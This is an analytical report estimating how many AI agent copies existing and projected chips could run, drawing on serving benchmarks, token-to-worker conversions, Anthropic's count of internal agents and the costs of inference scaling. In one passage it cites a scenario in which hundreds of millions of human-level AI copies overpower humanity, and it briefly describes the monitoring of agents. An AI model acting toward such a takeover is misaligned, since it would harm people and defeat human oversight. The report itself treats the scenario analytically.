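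- for arithmetic, 1.5 milliseconds × B (1 for reading the input and 0.5 for writing the output);
- for moving data, 869 milliseconds + 0.5 milliseconds × B.

Serving software can do arithmetic and read memory at the same time, by processing the next batch's input while it waits for the current batch's data, so the total time is roughly the longer of the two. The two times are equal at 869 copies. Memory is the limit below that number, and adding a copy slows the others only a little. Above it, arithmetic is the limit, and each extra copy slows all the others. The table applies these formulas to an ideal rack without losses.

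| Copies at once | Time to write 1,000 tokens each | Tokens a second per copy | Tokens a second for the rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 seconds | 1,090 | 109,000 |
| 869 | 1.3 seconds | 767 | 667,000 |
| 5,000 | 7.5 seconds | 133 | 667,000 |
| 19,000 | 28.5 seconds | 35 | 667,000 |

An operator can run more copies by running each one more slowly, but only until their contexts fill the available memory. At 10 tokens a second each, the rack has enough computing power for about 67,000 copies, but their KV caches would take up nearly 19 terabytes. The memory left after storing the weights has room for about 46,000 copies.

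Real machines show the same trade-off at much lower numbers. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports two results that the industry consortium MLCommons published in November for Vera Rubin NVL72, the successor to these racks. With 1,536 requests at once, each received 31.9 tokens a second, and one in ten waited over nine seconds for its first token. With five, each received 160.9 tokens a second, and nine in ten got their first token within 0.2 seconds.

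### From one rack to 48,000

To account for the losses, Epoch AI compared its formulas with 111 test runs on Nvidia chips of Kimi K2.5, which has the same architecture. In the best fit, the chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their memory bandwidth (the rate at which they can read data), and each decoding step had a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds. The calculation also allows for speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large one checks them in a single pass. On these assumptions, a GB200 rack produces about 400,000 tokens a second with inputs of 8,000 tokens.

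This is an extrapolation, since the largest tests used far fewer chips than a full rack. Before the adjustment, the formulas overestimated the test results by a factor of five on average, although by less at high output.

Epoch AI scaled the result to the 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 GB300 racks sold by the end of 2025. It assumed that a user would accept no less than 35 tokens a second, close to the speed of several leading models at the time. Dividing the totals by 35 gives an upper bound on the number of copies. The last two columns below are calculated from Epoch AI's totals.

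| Input and output per request | Tokens a second | Copies at 35 tokens a second | Share of the 660 billion from simple division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 570 million | 3% |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 170 million | 0.9% |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 14 million | 0.08% |

Context length alone changes the count by a factor of 40. These counts are upper bounds for the GB200 and GB300 only, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. They assume that every chip sold is installed and runs only this model.

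Part of that factor of 40 comes from a simplification. Epoch AI treats every request as a single turn, so the rack has to read 128,000 tokens from scratch to write 1,000. While reading, the model compares each token with the earlier ones, and this work grows with the square of the length. Arithmetic therefore becomes the limit at only 130 copies with inputs of 25,000 tokens, and sooner with longer ones. (The article also describes long-context work as more deeply limited by memory, which doesn't fit its own single-turn formulas.)

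Agents usually reuse context from one step to the next. A programming agent, for example, runs a command, reads the result and continues from the same context, which the provider can keep in memory. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that over 85% of the tokens agents used on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, came from stored prompts. The figure covers only one platform, but it is consistent with agents reusing context.

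Reusing the context raises the estimate. A KV cache for 128,000 tokens takes up about 4.5 gigabytes, and the 48,000 racks have room for about 170 million of them. But at 30% of their memory bandwidth, the racks could read only about 50 million caches quickly enough to give each copy 35 tokens a second. That is more than three times the 14 million in the table, and speculative decoding would raise it further. Because memory bandwidth is the limit in this case, it is a better basis than FLOP per second for estimating the number of long-running agents.

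### Memory shipped through 2027

In an estimate published in October 2026, Li and Bye projected the number of agents further ahead. They started from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027, because its supply limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. They converted the shipments into GB300-equivalents, the number of GB300 chips the memory could equip, and multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run at once.

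According to Epoch AI's summary, the range of 33–171 million agents for frontier models is also based on serving benchmarks and the cost of an agent-hour. The cost presumably stands in for direct measurements of closed models, because outsiders can't test these models on hardware of their choice.

Using benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient open-weight model with about 1.6 trillion parameters, Li and Bye estimated that the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents. That is 11 to 58 times as many, so the choice of model can matter as much as the length of the context. Anyone estimating the number of AGIs has to guess where in this range an AGI would fall, or whether it would need more memory than today's frontier models.

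The projected supply may also far exceed use. Data centres take time to build, so some chips will start running long after their memory ships. Li and Bye calculated that if only a fifth of the computing power served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6–5.3 trillion a year. Leading developers' revenue would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it kept growing fivefold each year. Unless prices fall a long way, many of these agents will have no paying work. A developer with an AGI might use those agents for its own research, in which case weak demand would be a poor reason to lower the estimate.

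### How fast the capacity is growing

If memory limits the number of agents, counting chips in H100-equivalents will understate the capacity of newer hardware. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, proposed an index that also accounts for memory and the links between chips. An article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), describes the workload behind it. Each request has 262,000 tokens of context already in the KV cache and adds about 1,000 new ones, and the index measures how many such requests a chip can handle at once. This workload is much closer to an agent's work than the single-turn requests in the May estimate. By this measure, a GB300 is worth eight H200s (a later chip of the H100 generation with more memory), although the GB300's advantage in peak arithmetic is far smaller.

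In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li applied the index to all chips sold by the second quarter of 2025 and all chips sold by the second quarter of 2026. Li estimated that capacity grew 4.6-fold (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1), while peak speed grew 2.6-fold. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300, accounted for 73% of the capacity but only 50% of the peak speed. Google's latest chip, the TPU v7, accounted for another 14%.

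The index is a theoretical measure that ignores how well the software works. When Epoch AI checked it against Kimi K3, a newer model from Moonshot AI, a GB300 delivered about half of the predicted output. If all chips fell short by the same proportion, the estimated number of agents would halve and the growth rate would stay the same. But software for new chips is often less mature, so the true growth may have been slower.

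Growth of 4.6 times a year is unlikely to continue for long. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, and if sales keep growing at that rate, growth in total capacity will slow towards 3.3 times a year. The latest change of chip generation also gave an unusually large boost. In Li's index, the next step, from the GB300 to the Vera Rubin VR200, is a gain of about 2.2 times per chip, compared with eight times for the last one. Over two years, the number of agents would grow 21-fold at 4.6 times a year, but 11-fold at 3.3 times a year.

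Growth in raw computing power shows the same slowdown. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, compared with Emberson's estimate of 3.3 times a year for the whole stock since 2022. Total memory bandwidth is growing faster, by 4.0 to 4.5 times a year, according to a separate Epoch AI estimate. This estimate counts chips shipped, some of which may never be installed, and leaves out smaller manufacturers such as Groq and Cerebras.

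### Tests that count agents directly

Two benchmarks now measure how many agents a real machine can serve. Both record requests from programming agents and replay them to the machine, increasing the number of simultaneous sessions.

Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a benchmark based on agents that fixed problems in public code repositories. A session lasts up to 200 turns, and each request has between 5,000 and 131,000 tokens of input, with a mean of about 27,000. The test doubles the number of agents until the machine misses its speed target, then searches for the highest number that meets it. DeepSeek V4 Pro has three targets of 20, 60 and 180 tokens a second per agent, with maximum waits for the first token of 10, 5 and 3 seconds respectively. Three quarters of requests have to reach the target speed, and 95% have to start in time.

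The main result is NVIDIA's claim that, at 180 tokens a second, its GB300 rack runs up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200. This is best treated as the top of the range. NVIDIA tuned the software for the GB300 rack, while Artificial Analysis configured the H200 and warned that it might have more room for improvement. The comparison also uses the fastest speed target. The power figure covers only the chips and their memory, so an estimate of how many agents a whole data centre could run must add the power for processors, networking and cooling.

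The recorded agents also use simulated tools, which respond after a median of one second. In real programming work, a set of tests can run for minutes while the agent produces no tokens. A machine could serve more agents if they waited this long, provided it had somewhere to store their contexts.

The other benchmark comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) uses 393 sessions in which the firm's own staff used Claude Code. It omits the original text but keeps the pattern of reuse and the timing, and it allows contexts of up to a million tokens. In the tests with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output, and one in a hundred had more than 675,000 tokens of input. AgentX plots a machine's total output against the speed and waiting time of each session, so readers can choose their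 own standard instead of relying on a fixed speed target.

One pair of results shows how memory determines the number of agents. Eight B300 chips running DeepSeek V4 Pro had room for about 43 million tokens of context in high-bandwidth memory. With 384 sessions running at once, 91% of the input was already in that memory. Eight B200 chips had room for 22 million tokens. With 196 sessions, 73% of the input was in high-bandwidth memory and nearly 20% came from the server's slower ordinary memory. Both machines had room for about 112,000 tokens per session in high-bandwidth memory. The B300 has 50% more memory than the B200, but the model's weights take up the same space on both, so the B300 has nearly twice as much left for context.

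The B300 result works out to 48 agents per chip. At that density, Li and Bye's 1.9 billion agents would need about 40 million such chips, 12 times the number of GB200s and GB300s Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. This is only a rough check, because the 384 sessions were a test load, not the most the machine could serve at a set speed.

Software can matter almost as much as hardware. In one test of another open-weight model, MiniMax M3, a group of GB200 chips reused only 29% of the input from memory when it could have reused 96%. This happened because each chip kept its own part of the cache, so when a session returned to a different chip, its input had to be processed again. At a slightly higher load, this arrangement produced 40% fewer tokens than a simpler one on the same type of chip. An estimate of how many agents a stock of chips can run may therefore rise noticeably within months,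 without new hardware.

Neither benchmark is fully independent of the companies it tests. Artificial Analysis designed its test over a year of work with chip makers, inference providers and customers, and publishes results from configurations that chip makers submit. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* calls the firm's benchmark independent and vendor neutral, and says the firm spent more than $3 million on the AgentX data. But Quilici and colleagues thank engineers at Nvidia and AMD for "massive contributions" and list Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and OpenAI among the project's supporters. Anthropic added two features to Claude Code to make the recordings possible, and SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX™ supporters* carries an endorsement from a vice-president at Google. These ties probably do little harm to the comparison between chips, since SemiAnalysis publishes its data and configurations and criticises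 both chip makers freely. But they encourage the companies to tune their software for these particular sessions, which could make the counts somewhat too high for other kinds of work.

### A forecast of fewer, faster copies

Operators may prefer fewer, very fast copies, particularly for research in which each step depends on the last. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in April 2025, predicted that at the end of 2027 a million copies would each think at 500 words a second, which it equates to 50 times human speed. They would run mostly on specialised inference chips, after large gains in algorithmic efficiency.

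At three quarters of a word per token, 500 words a second is about 670 tokens a second, so a million copies would produce about 670 million tokens a second. That is about 3% of Epoch AI's short-context estimate for the Blackwell chips of 2025, but more than its estimate for contexts of 128,000 tokens.

The speed of each copy is much harder to achieve. With a delay of 5 milliseconds per step, a copy can take at most 200 steps a second, however few others share the machine. Speculative decoding at three tokens a step would allow 600 tokens a second. Artificial Analysis's fastest target for DeepSeek V4 Pro is 180 tokens a second, and the Vera Rubin rack reached 161 with five requests. The forecast therefore depends on its specialised chips. Smaller models already run at such speeds. Artificial Analysis plans a target of 2,000 tokens a second for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, based on services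 now on the market.

The "50 times human speed" figure also depends on a human rate of 10 words a second. Epoch AI estimated from timed software tasks that a person at work produces the equivalent of 28 to 280 tokens a second. On that estimate, these copies would work about 2 to 24 times as fast as a person.

### Closed models and finished work

All of the direct measurements use open-weight models, because leading developers don't publish the size or design of their own. Epoch AI tried to infer the size of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from its price per output token, which was 7.5 times that of Kimi K2.6. It guessed that half of OpenAI's price was profit and that Moonshot AI charged close to cost. On those assumptions, GPT-5.5 would cost nearly four times as much to serve as Kimi K2.6, and the same chips could run about a quarter as many copies. Quilici and colleagues use Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion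 parameters, as a stand-in for Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Fable 5, which they place in the same size range, though Anthropic has not confirmed this. A model that large doesn't fit on a single server with eight B200 chips. If AGI is larger still, or keeps much longer contexts, fewer copies could run, and tests of today's open models can't show how many fewer.

The tests also can't show how many human professionals these agents would replace. Both benchmarks use recordings in which the course of the session is already set, including the results of every tool. A machine passes Artificial Analysis' test if the tokens arrive on time and its shortcuts have not made the model less accurate, so the number of agents it can serve doesn't depend on whether the recorded sessions succeeded.

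## Estimates from observed use: tokens served and agents running

The number of AI systems that could run can also be estimated from current use. Some estimates convert the number of tokens that models produce for users into an equivalent amount of human work, and a few count running agents directly. Both kinds reflect today's systems and demand, so they can fall far below what the hardware could support.

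### Seven million workers at OpenAI

Epoch AI's autumn 2025 calculation for OpenAI is the most complete attempt of this kind. It estimates the company's daily tokens in two ways.

- From hardware: about 480,000 H100-equivalents were running models, enough for around 10^25 FLOP a day at realistic utilisation. GPT-5 probably needs 100 billion to 600 billion FLOP per token, so these chips could produce roughly 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day.
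- From traffic: ChatGPT users sent 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, 5.8 times as many as a year earlier. Epoch AI projected about 4 billion a day by September. At 4,000 tokens per message that makes 16 trillion tokens, and a further quarter for the API (the interface through which other companies' software uses the model) brings it to 20 trillion.

A mixture of the two has a median of about 19 trillion tokens a day. Only the message counts in this calculation come from observation; message length and the API's share are assumptions.

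Epoch AI then applied its two conversion rates. At the speed of human thought (240,000 tokens a working day), 19 trillion tokens match the output of about 80 million people. At the rate from METR's software tasks (800,000 to 8 million tokens), they match the output of 2.4 million to 24 million people. Combining the two rates, Epoch AI got a median estimate of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

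The figure of 7 million is the amount of human work that these tokens could match if OpenAI used them all on tasks GPT-5 can do. For comparison, the world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff. Most of the tokens were replies to people using ChatGPT, so OpenAI's data centres were not running 7 million agents.

### Why the interval is so wide

The two ends of the interval differ by a factor of 750, mostly because of the conversion. The number of tokens a day varies by a factor of 10 in the hardware calculation, while the number of tokens in a working day varies by a factor of 33, from 240,000 to 8 million. If the two ranges are independent and equally reliable, the conversion accounts for about 70% of the variance on a logarithmic scale. Uncertainty about OpenAI's chip stock, which Epoch AI put at 800,000 to 1.4 million H100-equivalents, adds little by comparison.

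The most pessimistic values in both ranges give 1.25 million workers, and the most optimistic give about 420 million. The published lower end is 400,000, so the code behind the article must allow for more pessimistic values than the text does.

The conversion based on software tasks seems clearly better, because it compares finished work with finished work. The thinking-speed conversion treats a GPT-5 token as equivalent to a token of human thought, and there is no particular reason to expect that. Epoch AI kept both because the conversion rate depends on the task. For example, GPT-5 translates a text with far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking time would suggest, and METR's tasks don't cover that kind of work. The combined median is close to the middle of the software range (about 7.6 million), so the thinking-speed conversion apparently does little except raise the top of the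 interval.

Epoch AI also compared its result with the older method of dividing computing power by that of a human brain. At 10^15 FLOP per second for each brain, 10^25 FLOP a day is enough for about 100,000 workers. The article calls this around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but 7 million is only 70 times 100,000. (A ratio of 500 would fit a median of 50 million.)

Part of the remaining gap arises because the 100,000 brains run day and night, while each digital worker represents an eight-hour workday. If the brains also work eight hours a day, the same computation supports about 350,000 of them, and the gap shrinks to a factor of 20. The rest arises because GPT-5 needs less computation than a brain for the tasks it can do. Epoch AI's ranges imply that GPT-5 uses between 8 × 10^16 and 5 × 10^18 FLOP for a day's software work, while a brain at 10^15 FLOP per second would use 3 ×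 10^19 FLOP in eight hours.

### Tokens read and tokens written

Estimates also depend on which tokens are counted. A model reads input and writes output, and only the output resembles human thinking or typing. Epoch AI checked its figure of 19 trillion tokens against Google, whose models handled 980 trillion tokens in July 2025. Epoch AI put that at around 35 trillion a day and concluded that its own figure was probably in the right range. In a later article on a possible compute crunch, however, it judged that Google's totals very likely include input as well as output.

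The average request has around 6,000 tokens of input and 800 of output, according to OpenRouter data that Epoch AI cites. At this ratio, Google's models would have written only about 4 trillion of the 35 trillion tokens, so the comparison gives little support to an estimate of 19 trillion written tokens at OpenAI.

The assumed 4,000 tokens per ChatGPT message may have the same problem. If the average reply were 800 tokens long, the traffic method would give 4 trillion tokens a day, and the estimate of 7 million workers would fall to about 1.5 million. But GPT-5 often writes long hidden reasoning before it answers, which raises the average, so the true number may well lie between the two estimates.

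### The same calculation with 2026 data

OpenAI's hardware has grown since then. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the company used 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. About half of its computing power that year went to running models. Half of the December total is 870,000 H100-equivalents, 1.8 times the figure in the original calculation. If nothing else had changed, the estimate of 7 million workers would rise to about 13 million.

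This measurement is still indirect. Developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) infers the totals largely from electrical power and spending. OpenAI's newer models may also need more or less computation per token than GPT-5, and more or fewer tokens per task.

Token data are more direct. Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) puts the company's monthly token total at 9.7 trillion in 2024, roughly 480 trillion in 2025 and over 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026, or about 105 trillion a day. For all providers together, Epoch AI cites an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View of 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 440 trillion a day.

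The table applies Epoch AI's two conversions to these totals, assuming eight input tokens per output token, the ratio Epoch AI used for Google.

| Tokens counted | Read and written per day | Written per day | Workers, by thinking speed | Workers, by software tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, May 2026 | 105 trillion | 12 trillion | 49 million | 1.5–15 million |
| All providers, early 2026 | 440 trillion | 49 trillion | 200 million | 6–61 million |

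These results are even rougher than the one for OpenAI. Many of Google's tokens are summaries of search results, probably generated by small models, and the rate for GPT-5 on programming tasks does not obviously apply to them.

The ratio of input to output matters nearly as much as the conversion. Epoch AI puts the average programming agent's request at around 25,000 tokens of input and pairs this with 1,000 of output. If all the world's traffic had that ratio, the last entry in the table would fall to 2–21 million workers. The recorded Claude Code sessions in SemiAnalysis's benchmark had a median of 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output, and applying that ratio would reduce the entry to between 260,000 and 2.6 million. An agent's context may be counted again at every step, so a provider's total can rise steeply while the amount of new text barely changes. Total tokens processed therefore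 becomes a worse measure of work as agents account for more traffic.

Growth rates have the same weakness, and they also seem to be falling. Epoch AI wrote in May 2026 that demand was growing about tenfold a year, both at Google and across all providers. Google's own totals rose nearly 50-fold in the year to May 2025 but only about sevenfold in the year after. Its API handled seven billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025). A year later it handled nearly 32 billion, about 4.6 times as many, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026). The latest quarter's increase was 40%, which would be slightly less than fourfold growth if it continued for a year. The API is only one channel at one company, but it is the one outside developers use to run agents on Google's models.

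### Token use inside companies

Figures for single employers avoid some of these difficulties, because most of the tokens go to people's jobs. Epoch AI cites a report that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, counting input and output. At 25 input tokens per output token, this is around 1 million output tokens per employee per day. That is equivalent to four digital workers per employee by thinking speed, or between an eighth of a worker and slightly more than one by the software-task rate. At the software-task rate, the whole company's AI use matched between 11,000 and 106,000 people.

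The second, lower range seems much more believable. If Meta had added four productive workers for each employee, the effect on its output would be easy to see. Even the lower range assumes that staff used the tokens productively, and the total doesn't separate out tokens spent on failed attempts or idle experiments.

According to other reports, some software engineers at Apple are allowed to spend up to $300 a day on tokens, though actual use could be much lower. At Anthropic's prices for Claude Opus 4.7, $300 buys about 5 million written tokens, enough for 0.6 to 6 workers at the software-task rate.

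Epoch AI extended both cases to the world's roughly 30 million software engineers, about 47% of whom use AI daily, according to a 2025 survey. If all the daily users matched Meta's or Apple's levels, they would need 10 trillion to 350 trillion written tokens a day. The high figure assumes they spend Apple's full allowance on a cheap open-weight model, so it is best read as a scenario for demand.

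Google reports that over 375 of its customers each processed more than a trillion tokens in the year to May 2026. A trillion tokens a year is 2.7 billion a day, of which about 105 million are output if there are 25 input tokens for each output token. That corresponds to between 13 and 130 workers by the software-task rate, or 440 by thinking speed. Even 440 would probably be a small addition to the workforce of a company large enough to use this many tokens.

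### Anthropic's 30,000 agents

Customer traffic leaves out the agents that a developer runs for itself. This omission may be large, judging from Anthropic's IPO filing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that at most 27% of the company's computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. At least 66% went to training, research and internal use of Claude, which the filing doesn't separate.

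In September 2026 Anthropic published a direct count of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Reuters gives the same number and also limits it to the main platform (Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*), while Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, writes of "over 30,000" at the company. The narrower wording is safer, and under it the count excludes agents on the company's other internal platforms and everything customers run, including all their Claude Code sessions.

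The figure of 30,000 counts concurrent agents, so it can be compared with the capacity estimates. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had about 1.19 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. Even if each agent occupied a whole H100-equivalent, 30,000 agents would use 2.5% of that stock, and serving tests suggest that many agents can share one chip. Anthropic could evidently run far more agents. The published figures don't show what limited the number, which could be competing uses of the chips, a shortage of suitable tasks or a lack of staff time to direct the agents.

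Mint also reports that Anthropic's monitoring system analysed more than 1 billion agent decisions in August. If all of them came from these 30,000 agents, each agent averaged one decision about every 80 seconds, day and night. That could mean that all the agents worked steadily, pausing while programs ran, or that a smaller number were busy while many waited.

Thirty thousand agents is about three times the combined staff of the frontier AI companies, which Epoch AI puts at roughly 10,000. Because agents run around the clock, they work as many hours a week as 126,000 full-time employees. But Anthropic's own measure of automation is a reason not to treat these hours as equal to human ones. Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In most of the remaining work it collaborates under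 closer direction, and it does not operate fully on its own in any measured area.

### Why nobody has a census

Anthropic can count these agents because it sends every action they take through one monitor. No similar monitor covers agents worldwide, and even if one did, people would first have to agree on what to count.

If the average session on Anthropic's platform lasts half an hour, the same activity could be reported as 30,000 agents running at once, 1.4 million agents a day or over 500 million agents a year. Forecasts of "billions of agents" therefore need careful reading, especially when they come from companies that sell agents. They might refer to sessions started over a year, assistants that customers have set up but rarely use, or agents running at the same time. Li and Bye's figure of 1.9 billion is an estimate of how many agents hardware could support, not a prediction of use.

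Surveys count the organisations that use agents. Anthropic's research among organisations found that 57% used agents for work with several stages, and 16% had extended them to processes that span several teams. Such a survey gives a company with two agents the same weight as one with 20,000, so it doesn't show how many agents are running. The AI Agent Index has the same limitation because it lists products.

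Idle agents create an even larger discrepancy. An agent that checks a mailbox for five minutes a day always exists as a product, but it would take 288 such agents to keep one copy running on average. All 288 would appear in a count of registered accounts, but they would add very little to a count based on tokens.

Agents also start other agents. In a study of Claude Code use, Anthropic sorted sessions into nine types of work, one of which is directing other agents or automated pipelines. Even with an agreed rule for counting these additional agents, their number can change from one minute to the next.

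Some agents are not visible to any developer. A provider knows how many tokens a business customer uses but may not know whether they went to one busy agent or a thousand slow ones. With open-weight models, the developer doesn't know the number of tokens either, because anyone can run the model on their own machines. The five large American developers that Epoch AI tracks used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, when the world had over 15 million, so about 60% of the world's AI computing power was outside these companies. Much of it trains models, recommends videos or does other work that involves no agents, but nobody publishes how much runs agents. A register of agents would have to deal with the same gaps and would probably miss privately run agents most often.

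## What a unit of human-level work costs

Most counts of AGIs assume that each copy would need about as much computation as an existing model. It might need far more if the first AGI reaches human level through inference scaling, which means doing more computation on each task. Fewer copies could then run on the same chips.

### The expensive first copies

OpenAI previewed its o3 model in December 2024. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports that o3's strongest setting cost about $3,000 a task on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. If a person takes five minutes to solve a puzzle, the equivalent of an hour of human work cost about $36,000.

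The price of $3,000 per task led to an objection to Karnofsky's scenario, in which several hundred million human-level copies overpower humanity. If 300 million copies each did one such task a day, they would cost $900 billion a day. One reply is that running many copies in parallel is a form of inference scaling, so the same hardware could run either a few slow but brilliant systems or many ordinary ones. But if all those ordinary copies are needed to do one professional's task, they count as one worker, and the objection stands. The $3,000 figure is now out of date, but the reasoning doesn't depend on it.

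*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord 2025), a technical report for the research organisation GovAI, sets out the general argument. Amodei's estimate of "millions" of copies rests on the assumption that a model's ability comes mostly from pre-training, the initial training on a large body of text. If developers instead use 100 times more computation each time the model does a task, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies, or the same number at a hundredth of the speed. In the second case, Amodei's copies would run at 0.1 to 1 times human speed instead of 10 to 100 times.

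Ord compares the inference-scaled system with an equally capable model that got all its ability from pre-training. For that comparison, 1% is probably too low. He cites research suggesting that using ten times more computation on a task is worth 3 to 10 times more pre-training, so a hundredfold increase is worth 9 to 100 times more. If a developer split that extra training compute evenly between model size and data, the model would be 3 to 10 times larger, and each token would take 3 to 10 times as much computation. Fewer copies of the larger model could therefore run too, and the inference-scaled system would have about 3–10% as many copies as the larger model.

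Ord expects that human-level AI may at first cost more than the people it could replace. This would weaken a feedback loop in which large profits from AGIs pay for more chips to run more AGIs. He sees this as an advantage because researchers could study such systems, and policymakers could see them demonstrated, before they had much effect on society.

Evidence is mixed on how much recent progress depends on inference scaling. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rises 3- to 18-fold a year. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, scores improve about half as fast when the cost of running the test is held constant. Higher spending matters much less on tests of competition mathematics and software repair. They suggest that reinforcement learning may explain this, since it can improve a model without directly making it more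 expensive to run.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that rising costs mostly reflect longer tasks. It estimates that frontier models complete tasks at their 50% horizon (the length of task at which they succeed half the time) for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share has not risen as models have improved. Longer tasks don't explain the GPQA-Diamond result, since those questions have not become longer, but both findings can be true if the cost of answering a question has risen from a very low level.

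The 3% figure is a good reason to doubt that the first AGI must cost more than human labour. Even if it covers only the cost of an attempt, so that a success costs 6%, a developer could spend 16 times as much to improve reliability before reaching the human wage, leaving aside the cost of checking the work. But the figure applies only to tasks that current models can already do about half the time. An AGI must also do the tasks that current models fail, which are the ones most likely to need a lot of extra computation.

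Developers can at least limit that computation to the tasks that need it. Ord's example is using 1,000 times more computation on a hard mathematics problem than on a simple, intuitive task. Suppose 5% of a job needs 1,000 times the usual computation and the rest needs the usual amount. The whole job then takes about 51 times the usual computation, almost all of it for the hard 5%. A company could leave the hard part to its staff and run about fifty times as many copies on the rest, though a system that is too expensive to use on the hard part may not count as AGI.

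### Spending during training instead

Developers can reverse the effect on the number of copies by using inference scaling during training. They can let a model think for a long time, keep its best results and train a new model to produce them directly. This makes training more expensive without making each copy more expensive to run.

Ord's main example is AlphaGo Zero, the system DeepMind built to play the board game Go. It improved through a repeated cycle:

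1. A neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning.
2. A search procedure consulted the network thousands of times to look ahead, which made it a much stronger and more expensive player.
3. Two of these stronger players played 25,000 games against each other.
4. DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves that the search chose and the results of the games, then started again with the improved network.

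After 40 days, the system had a rating of 5,185 with search, far above the low 3,000s of the best human players. Without search, the network was still rated 3,055, roughly the level of a professional, and used a tiny fraction of the computation per move. That is encouraging for anyone who wants many human-level copies, because they don't need the superhuman ability that search adds.

The method is less certain to work for language models, because Go has an exact winner and most professional work has no comparable test. Ord points out that the process could stop improving after a few cycles, need ever larger models or take years of engineering. As of October 2025, he had seen no laboratory use the full cycle successfully on a language model. Simpler versions are more plausible, and he mentions reports that OpenAI may have trained o3 partly on data from many runs of its predecessor, o1.

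If the method does work, the reuse argument also implies that more copies could run. Training on a great deal of generated text takes more chips or more time. If the developer uses more chips, those chips can later run copies of a model that costs no more per task.

The first convincing demonstration of AGI will probably use a lot of computation per task, because the developer can increase that without waiting for another training run. A version trained on the results, and cheaper to run, would likely follow some months later.

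### Correcting for weaker tokens

Stewart Hunter and Taylor represent the extra computation with a factor they call capabilities per token (k), which compares the value of an AI's token with that of a person's. An AI with k = 1 needs as many tokens as a person to do the same work, and one with k = 0.001 needs 1,000 times as many.

An AI that needs 1/k times as many tokens uses 1/k times as much computation to match one person. The count is therefore multiplied by k:

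copies = k × computing power available ÷ (computing power per token × human tokens per second)

The formula in *Counting AGIs* divides by k when it should multiply. Its denominator is "Inference per AGI × Capabilities per Token", so a small k raises the count. For 2030, the chip method gives 49.5 million AGIs at human reading speed. With k = 0.001, the printed formula would raise this to 49.5 billion. The next table gives the correct figure, 49,500, so Stewart Hunter and Taylor evidently multiplied by k.

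The table's flat-cost column uses Davidson's rate of 13.3 tokens a second, although the table is meant to use reading speed. At reading speed, the column should start from about 15 billion copies instead of 6.1 billion. The brain column shouldn't include k, because its estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second doesn't involve tokens. Multiplying the column's counts by 0.001 amounts to assuming that AGI needs 1,000 times as much computation as a brain, and that assumption needs its own justification.

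Stewart Hunter and Taylor try values of the correction factor k down to 0.0001 and lower but don't measure it. The two conversion rates behind the estimate of seven million digital workers at OpenAI provide a rough measurement. Dividing the thinking-speed rate (240,000 tokens a day) by the software-task rate (800,000 to 8 million) puts k between 0.03 and 0.3. The chip method gives about 31 million copies in 2030 at thinking speed, and multiplying by k reduces that to between 0.9 million and 9 million. Estimates that start from the software-task rate already include this correction and shouldn't be multiplied by k again.

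The value of k varies by task. GPT-5 probably has a k above 1 for translation, but its k is effectively zero for any task it can't do, however many tokens it uses. The computation per token also varies between models. A model a tenth of the size that needs five times as many tokens does the same work with half the computation, despite its lower k. The computation needed to produce an hour's worth of finished human work accounts for both effects, so it is a more useful unit than the token.

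### How fast the cost falls

The cost of human-level work has fallen very quickly for work that benchmarks can measure. In *The plunging price of thought* (September 2026), Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI tracked the cost of reaching fixed levels of performance on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. In their comparison, electricity, computing, batteries and DNA sequencing never became cheaper so quickly. Their estimate uses the cheapest way of reaching each level, across all models, reasoning settings and token budgets.

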